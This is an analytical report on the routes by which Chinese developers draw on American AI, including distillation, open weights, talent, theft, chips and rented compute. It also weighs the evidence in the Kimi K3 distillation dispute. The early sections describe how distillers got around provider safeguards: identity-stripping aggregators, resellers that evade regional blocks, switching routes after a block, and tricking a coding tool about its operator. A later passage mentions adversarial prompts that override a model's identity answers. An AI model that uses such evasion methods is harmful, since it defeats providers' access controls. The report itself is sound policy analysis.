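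They say the companies sent requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators that strip out information about the user. Chinese resellers known as "transfer stations" got around the American developers' regional blocks. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another, and they checked the answers for signs that the provider had tampered with them.

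The agencies advise American developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic had tried this with Claude Fable 5 in June and dropped it within days after researchers objected.

For each company, the agencies list the American models it used and the skills it wanted. They say Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's skills, including software engineering and customer-service dialogue. MiniMax wanted to improve its M2 model's reasoning and software engineering, and also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. StepFun, which Anthropic had not accused, used Claude and GPT-5 models for coding and agent work. According to Stan's (2026) summary, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

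The dates in the DeepSeek entry are inconsistent. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, when only two of the twelve, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were certainly available. Six others came out later: Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September.

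The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 several times and released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, late enough for it to have learned from every model on the list. The MiniMax entry would also have to mean a later version, because M2 came out in October 2025 and one of its supposed sources, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November. But if "V3" includes V3.2, DeepSeek was still distilling in the autumn of 2025, and the agencies' end date of mid-2025 is wrong. Later versions can't explain the R1 entry, because DeepSeek last updated R1 on 28 May 2025, before four of the listed models existed.

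The original R1 made DeepSeek famous and persuaded many people that China could reach the frontier cheaply. Of the models on the agencies' list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time to train it, and neither is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the obvious choice for training a reasoning model at the time, isn't on the list. DeepSeek may still have used o1 or other American models, but the list is weak evidence that it did.

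The Moonshot entry also has smaller oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs is hard to call theft. It also lists both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which is a nickname for the same model. These errors suggest that whoever compiled the lists did little checking, though they don't show that the accusations are false.

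The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek said at the time that the figure covered only V3's final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it is certainly incomplete. But the price of the answers from American models would have added little to it. If distillation made V3 much cheaper, it did so by replacing research, and the agencies don't estimate how much research it replaced.

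The agencies' most important judgement is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The reason they give is that the campaigns were very large and sophisticated. That is evidence that the companies wanted the data badly, but not of how much the data contributed. To measure the contribution, the agencies would have to compare the distilled data's effect with that of the companies' own data, engineering and reinforcement learning, and the advisory's company entries contain no such comparison.

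Other critics of Chinese distillation are more cautious. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models in his summary but "not decisive" in his conclusion.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The most disputed case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. According to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), Moonshot said K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, which was then the most advanced model widely available. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist". *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios offered no evidence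 that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3.

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically the next day that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable had become available on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

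Xian's timeline omits part of Fable 5's release history. Anthropic first released the model on 9 June, but temporary US export controls stopped access about three days later. Access resumed on 1 July. Moonshot therefore had a few days in June and about two weeks in July to use the model, unless it found a way to use it while access was suspended.

Fable 5 can't have contributed to K3's design or pretraining, because each takes far longer than two weeks for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Collecting Fable 5's answers is much quicker. At the average rate that Anthropic reported for Moonshot between May and July, 15 days would yield about 3.75 million exchanges, more than the company's entire February total. A developer can fine-tune a finished model on a selection of those within days.

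Data from Fable 5 is hard to fit into the rest of K3's training process. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Moonshot's technical report, Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning to produce several specialised versions, and finally trained a single model on the specialists' outputs. Fable 5's reasoning traces would be most useful in the first stage, which Moonshot had probably finished before July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 for a last round of fine-tuning or to grade answers. That might have improved particular skills, but it could hardly account for most of what K3 can do.

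Older Claude models are a more plausible source. *Moonshot, Revisited* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and concluded that Moonshot had trained it on data from an older Claude model, not Fable 5. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* also judges K3 "somewhat distilled". Xian's reply concerns only Fable 5 and doesn't address this possibility. Moonshot had not disclosed its training data when K3 launched, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

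Users also posted screenshots of K3 calling itself Claude. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot had been forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, so users who asked "Kimi" for its name on Moonshot's own service may have got an answer from Claude. This makes the screenshots weaker evidence that K3 was trained on Claude. Running the downloaded weights would rule out forwarding, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that Moonshot did not plan to release them until 27 July.

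In September the three agencies repeated the accusation and said that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Anthropic's report from the same month offers little support for the claim about Fable. It says that the Chinese campaigns targeted Opus-class models, the tier below Fable, and that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Opus. The only company it names as trying to distill Fable 5 is Zhipu, which wanted the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up because of its safeguards.

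Anthropic has a reason to say that its safeguards worked. It may have missed some of Moonshot's traffic, and the agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish. Even so, Anthropic owns the model and has been the most forthcoming of the accusers, so if it had solid evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5, it would probably have said so. On the public evidence, K3 probably learned something from Claude, but most likely from older models.

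### What Chinese papers and patents show

The best evidence from outside the American companies is a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that Chinese companies had developed software to automate it and hired specialists to prepare the material.

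Three of the papers show what this involves:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored it, then trained smaller Qwen models on it.
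- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems. The plans helped to train a smaller model to do the same.

In these papers, researchers describe their own work, so the evidence doesn't depend on an American company's claims. The Alibaba paper is the most significant, because it shows a leading developer's own staff training Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. But the papers describe small or specialised projects, and don't show what the companies' best models were trained on. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever is ahead.

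Reuters also found that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but government documents don't tell companies to distill American models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they can pay for one expensive answer from an American model and use it repeatedly in training. The same reason applies to distilling any strong model, including a Chinese one.

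In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found that Chinese military researchers had also used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese systems. AsiaOne carried the review in August in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Cheung, who reviewed dozens of papers, gives the example of members of a unit that may belong to the Rocket Force. They used GPT-3.5 to train smaller models to summarise computer code, and the smaller models did almost as well as GPT-3.5. Cheung points out that such papers appear one or two years after the work, so they show what Chinese researchers could do with the American models of 2023 and 2024.

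A team led by members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences looked for traces of American models in Chinese ones, using adversarial prompts to get past the models' trained answers about their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. The team ranked these two models and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus at or near the top for suspected distillation.

However, a model can pick up such an answer without anyone distilling it on purpose. People have posted many of their ChatGPT conversations online, and a developer that trains on web text will collect some of them.

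A watermark would be better evidence, because ordinary text is very unlikely to contain one by chance. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in July that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Cheung thinks the academy's study supports this, but output that identifies a model as Claude isn't a watermark. The government would need to show which models it tested and how. Even a real watermark could have come from text on the public web.

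### The Chinese replies

The Chinese government has answered more fully than the companies have. In July, the Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations over K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, saying they lacked "any actual evidence" or legal basis and pointing to the short time between the American and Chinese releases. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training.

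The ministry rejected the September advisory in similar terms the day after it came out. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) of Global Times report that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. They add that the agencies published no evidence.

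Chinese officials conceded slightly more in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials raised the collection of American models' outputs with Chinese regulators. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

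The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic and the three agencies accept this, but they object that the companies used false identities and broke the terms of service. The ministry's statements don't address that objection.

The ministry's claim about American companies has less public evidence behind it than the claims it was answering. The ministry named no company or model and gave no figures. American academics have trained models on the outputs of another developer's model without asking, as researchers did in 2023 when they tried to imitate ChatGPT, but they were studying the technique and had no competing product.

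American developers very probably train on the outputs of Chinese models, because these are good, cheap and free to download. Chinese developers usually permit this. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using their outputs to build competing models. To show a double standard, the ministry would need a case in which an American company broke a Chinese developer's terms, or trained on a closed American rival's outputs and went unpunished.

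### How strong the evidence is

Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have published papers about training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. There is also good evidence of large covert campaigns, but it depends heavily on Anthropic's account. That account includes dates, methods and, in some cases, the roles of the people involved. Such details would make a false account easier to refute, but the accused companies have offered little in reply.

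The three agencies name five of the same companies. This is only partial confirmation, because Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities. The agencies must have had other sources too, since they also list OpenAI, Google and xAI models. An outside auditor with access to the providers' logs could resolve much of the remaining doubt.

The accusations that distillation is the core of Chinese development and that Fable 5 was an important source for K3 matter most to the subsidy claim, but they have the weakest evidence. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In the Reuters report, neither side offered a way to measure how much distillation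 contributed.

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a developer trained on American models. An exchange may be a one-line reply or a long piece of reasoning, and many exchanges never become training examples. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, but most of them were requests to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot's total may include requests that it forwarded only to give its customers a better answer.

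A developer that collected more exchanges did not necessarily benefit proportionally more. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. If most of the gain comes from the first few hundred thousand good examples, the remaining millions in Alibaba's total may have added little, and DeepSeek's much smaller total may have been nearly as useful. Measuring the benefit would require training the same Chinese model with and without the American data, which only its developer could do.

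A rough test of which companies depend on distillation may soon be possible. In October Anthropic said that its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If that is right and other American developers manage the same, companies that depend on distillation should start to fall behind, though this could take a while because they can keep training on answers they have already collected.

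## Other routes from American research to Chinese developers

Even if American developers blocked all distillation, Chinese engineers could still read American papers, download American models, hire people who trained in the United States, write code with American AI assistants and train their models on American chips. On most of these routes, Americans are either paid for their work or chose to give it away, so "subsidy" describes them less well than it describes distillation. Chips may matter more than anything else to what Chinese developers can build, but "subsidy" fits them worst because American companies earn a great deal from selling them.

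### Published research

The leading Chinese language models build on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). DeepSeek trained R1 with a reinforcement learning method that its researchers adapted from one OpenAI published in 2017. Distillation also came from a publicly available Google paper.

Chinese developers paid nothing for published American research, but developers in Japan, India and Europe had the same papers for free and are further behind the American frontier. Published research therefore explains how Chinese companies could start building language models, but not why they are only months behind.

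Americans also learn from Chinese papers. Meta's Llama models use a way of encoding word order that researchers at a Chinese company published in 2021. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that China now publishes more AI papers than any other country, and that company researchers in both countries refer to models from both, with only a modest preference for their own.

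American companies have become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, data and training method, and gave competition as one of its reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. A Chinese engineer can still learn the principles from American papers but has to get the details of a current frontier model some other way. This secrecy probably makes distillation more attractive, because a model's answers reveal some of what its developer no longer publishes.

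Stopping all publication of AI research would do the United States a lot of harm. American universities and start-ups also rely on published papers, and companies that forbid publication find it harder to recruit researchers who want a public reputation.

### Open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights gives away more than publishing a paper does, because the developer has already paid for the training. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in 2024 that the detailed design of their first language model largely followed that of Meta's Llama, although they trained their own weights from scratch. A year later, alongside R1, DeepSeek released two smaller reasoning models that it had made by fine-tuning Llama on R1's answers. It used Meta's weights directly for these two models, but not for R1, its main model.

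Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers had adopted American open models extensively. They also counted how often developers copied language-model code to modify it. Around major American policy events, such as new chip controls, weekly copies per repository rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. Developers who are unsure of getting chips or closed models would have reason to put more work into what they can download, but these figures don't prove that the controls caused the rise.

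Chinese military researchers have used Llama too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including researchers from the army's Academy of Military Science had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta, whose terms forbid military use, called the use unauthorised and the model outdated. The more recent papers that Reuters reviewed in 2026 describe training on the outputs of closed models for a similar purpose. According to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* (2026), these researchers wanted small systems they could control and run on modest local hardware. An open-weight model can meet those needs without distillation.

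Less public evidence is available for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, though the September advisory lists the smaller model among Moonshot's sources.

Meta and OpenAI earn nothing directly from these downloads, and a licence can't stop developers in one country from getting files that anyone can copy. The two companies would have to stop releasing weights to close this route. American companies and universities would then lose the models too, and many would switch to Qwen or Kimi. The leading Chinese developers would lose little, since their own open models are now stronger than Llama.

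### Researchers and engineers

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google and Facebook before returning to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou.

Most of DeepSeek's staff have followed a path like Liang's. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

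These proportions may understate what the returnees contribute. People who have worked in a leading laboratory know which experiments failed there, something papers rarely mention, and they can teach colleagues who never went abroad. In a small company, a few such people could make a large difference. Moonshot had only about 300 employees when it released Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said a small, very talented team had made up for much of Moonshot's shortage of compute.

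The United States keeps far more Chinese researchers than these cases suggest. In the think tank MacroPolo's survey of authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, 38 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States. Most seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers working in the United States in 2019 and reported in 2025 that 87 were still there.

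The United States also gets tuition fees and several years of research from those who leave. Turning Chinese researchers away would therefore hurt American developers badly and might not hurt Chinese ones much. Anthropic's head of national security made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He said the United States benefits enormously from foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals, while China has so many graduates of its own that disruptions to migration threaten it less.

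### Theft

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, committed the best-documented theft of American AI secrets for a Chinese business. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his own cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

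In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires that the defendant intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft will do so, and prosecutors hadn't proved either. The theft convictions stand. The judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to the legal news service MLex. But Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

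On 1 September, a judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, an investment company and three related entities. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

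It isn't clear that the files helped anyone in China. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury he never used, transferred or tried to sell them. A defence lawyer could be expected to say this, but the two companies in the case were start-ups and not among the leading Chinese model developers. The stolen material also concerned Google's own chips and the systems built around them, so it would help a company designing chips more than one training models on Nvidia's chips.

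Other cases don't suggest that such thefts explain much of China's progress. A former Apple engineer pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing self-driving car secrets while leaving for the Chinese carmaker XPeng, and was sentenced to 120 days in prison. American companies accuse each other as well. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking secrets about its Grok models while leaving for a job at OpenAI.

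Stealing a frontier model's weights would be far more serious. The thief could run the model at once, remove its safeguards, and use its full output probabilities to train other models, which a distiller working through an API can't do. The American accusations against Chinese developers described in the previous section concern models' outputs, not stolen weights. The best-known leak of weights was of Meta's first Llama in March 2023, after Meta had shared the model with selected researchers.

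Companies may keep quiet about thefts, though, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has happened. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of its technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public.

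Better security is expensive, but it does not limit what honest customers can use. Companies employ many Chinese-born researchers, so treating them as suspects would do real harm.

### American coding assistants

Chinese engineers also use Claude and other American models for ordinary work, such as writing code, fixing bugs and monitoring training runs. In its May paper, Anthropic treats this use as a separate form of illicit access and warns that it could help Chinese developers approach parity by 2028.

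Distillation transfers capabilities from an American model to a Chinese one, which keeps them after access ends. An American coding assistant helps a Chinese developer's engineers work faster without changing the Chinese model's parameters. If the engineers lose access, they keep the code they have written but lose the assistant's help. A company can use the same conversations for both purposes by saving its engineers' sessions and training on them later.

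The main evidence is again what Anthropic reported in September about SenseTime and Zhipu. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time Claude saved the two companies. The benefit of using Claude should shrink as Chinese models improve. According to early assessments cited by The Decoder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so a Moonshot engineer who lost access to Claude would have a decent substitute.

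American developers do earn money here, at least when the accounts are genuine. Chhabra told the senators that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese groups anywhere in the world, and that no other frontier developer had gone so far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. Some of those customers presumably wanted help with their work and never trained a model.

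### Chips sold to China

American law allows Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, to sell some of its products to China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips there in 2024. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year. Most of the Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had made less powerful to stay within the export limits. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s.

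Since January 2026 the government has also considered licences for the more powerful H200. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that this could lead to exports of up to a million chips. That many chips would give Chinese developers about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in the year.

Chinese customers pay for these chips, and Nvidia can spend the proceeds on designing better ones. In that sense, Chinese companies help to fund American research. Jin and colleagues note that Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on its inventory when the US government began to require export licences for the H20. Nvidia profits from the sales, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to compete with the models the buyers train.

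Chips may well contribute more to Chinese models than any other American input, because every stage of development requires them, including distillation and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could allow China to close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, since it competes with Chinese developers for customers and with other buyers for chips, but it also cites several Chinese executives who name the chip shortage as a chief constraint.

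### Smuggled chips

Smugglers bring chips into China that American companies may not sell there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

The low end has the firmest support, because indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. The rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling. The smuggled share also depends on how much compute China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates Chinese demand at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and if that is also the total supply, the share is closer to a quarter. Customs records add some support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia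 in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

The Supermicro prosecution illustrates how smuggling can work. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw and Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan, got a South-East Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The group allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers in warehouses to deceive inspectors. A security camera filmed a broker, Willy Sun, preparing some of the dummies, and prosecutors say he used a hair dryer to move the labels and serial numbers.

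The $2.5 billion usually quoted for this case is the value of everything the South-East Asian company bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have given a firm figure for only part of what reached China, at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Assuming an eight-chip server cost $400,000, that would be about 10,000 chips, compared with the 2,048 DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

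Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. The week before Sun's plea, prosecutors charged a California man with sending another $300 million of AI servers to China.

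A GB300 rack, one of Nvidia's newest and most powerful products, also turned up in a Chinese data centre linked to a woman suspected of spying for Beijing, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, in Chinese AI models. The traces are weaker evidence of smuggling, because a Chinese developer can train a model on Blackwell chips located outside China.

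American manufacturers usually get their normal price for smuggled chips, and any extra that Chinese buyers pay goes to intermediaries. To prevent smuggling, the United States has to pay for inspectors and prosecutors, and it loses sales that were already illegal.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese developers can use restricted chips by renting them in another country. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, describes a common compromise in which companies train their models in South-East Asia, because training needs the better chips, and serve customers from data centres in China. Renting chips abroad was mostly legal at the time. A company broke American rules if it was on a sanctions or export blacklist and had no licence, if it hid its ownership behind a shell company, or if it moved the chips to China.

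Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, also said the company had trained its models on GB300 chips in Thailand to get around the export controls. Even if he is right about the chips, renting them would have been illegal in only one of those cases.

South-East Asia has built a great deal of this capacity. The contracted capacity of data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Caijing. Nvidia now bills about 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore and says that more than 99 per cent of the equipment goes elsewhere. The company denies that any of this indicates illegal diversion to China, and a billing address in Singapore is not enough to show that it does.

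How much cloud capacity Chinese developers use is very uncertain, because cloud providers don't publish the number. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers. The lower figure is about the same as Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips, and the upper figure is several times China's own total.

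Americans earn money from this route because Nvidia sells the chips and American investors finance many of the buildings. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports a New York Times finding that at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came from companies with part-Chinese ownership or Chinese customers. Wall Street banks, hedge funds and state pension administrators had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese ties that build, supply or run data centres in the region.

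They will lose some of that business as Washington restricts chip exports to the four countries. By 1 December 2026 Nvidia had told local partners that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Chinese companies had been rushing to reserve overseas capacity since at least mid-November, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

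Chinese developers also have alternatives to renting the best Nvidia hardware. Liu writes in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and others have found they can train models by linking large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. Shen (2026) writes in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that a growing number of Chinese developers are trying out domestic chips for the earlier stages of training. Both options are probably slower or more expensive than renting, or the companies would have switched sooner. But blocking rentals would push more Chinese money towards Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

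The evidence column in the table below covers whether each route is in use. How much each route adds to Chinese models is far less certain.

| Route | Payment to the American side | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Often the normal price of the answers, but nothing for the right to train on them | Good, though mostly from Anthropic |
| Published research | None, by the authors' choice | Very strong |
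| Open-weight models | None, by the developer's choice | Strong for Llama, thin for gpt-oss |
| Researchers and engineers | Tuition and years of work | Strong |
| Theft | None | Convictions for trade secrets, little public evidence on model weights |
| Coding assistants | Normal fees, if the account is genuine | Fair, mostly from Anthropic |
| Licensed chips | Full price | Very strong |
| Smuggled chips | Usually full price, from an intermediary | Strong, but the quantity is uncertain |
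| Rented computing | Price of the chips and returns to investors | Strong, but the quantity is very uncertain |

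## How far behind Chinese models are, and why

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best Chinese model was about four to five months behind the best American one on pooled benchmark scores. Other measures of the gap range from a few weeks to nine months, mostly because people compare different models on different dates. It is harder to establish why the gap is so short, because several possible causes would produce similar evidence.

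### Three ways to measure the gap

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's general ability to its expected result, so doing well on a hard test counts for more than doing well on an easy one. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

On this index, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and K3 scores 157.3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released two weeks after K3, scores 156.4. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so K3's five-point deficit represents a little over four months of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a model completing tasks twice as long.

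Comparing release dates gives a similar estimate. K3 beat GPT-5.3 Codex, which held the record in early February, but not GPT-5.4 Pro, which took it in early March. American companies therefore reached K3's level four to five months before Moonshot did. The scores are uncertain by two or three points each way, and K3's margin of error alone is consistent with a gap of three to seven months.

Other rankings measure which models' answers users prefer. On Arena, the best-known site of this kind, people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model that leads by d points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes. In an autumn listing, Fable 5 is rated 1506 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash 1475, so users would prefer Fable 5 about 54 per cent of the time.

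These rankings partly reflect taste. In Arena's July table, reproduced in MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026), K3 was tenth, behind Google's eight-month-old Gemini 3 Pro but ahead of every OpenAI model. On Epoch AI's index, several OpenAI models were well above both K3 and Gemini 3 Pro. K3 came first in Arena's separate ranking for web-page design, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. No Chinese model had led that ranking before.

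The third measure comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests Chinese models itself. In its latest overall estimate, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the US frontier, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, and developers can't have trained on the questions in two of those benchmarks, according to a copy of its findings, *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*.

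CAISI has tested K3 only on cyberattack skills, together with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 well below the leading American models but doesn't estimate the gap in months. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

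### Why the figures disagree

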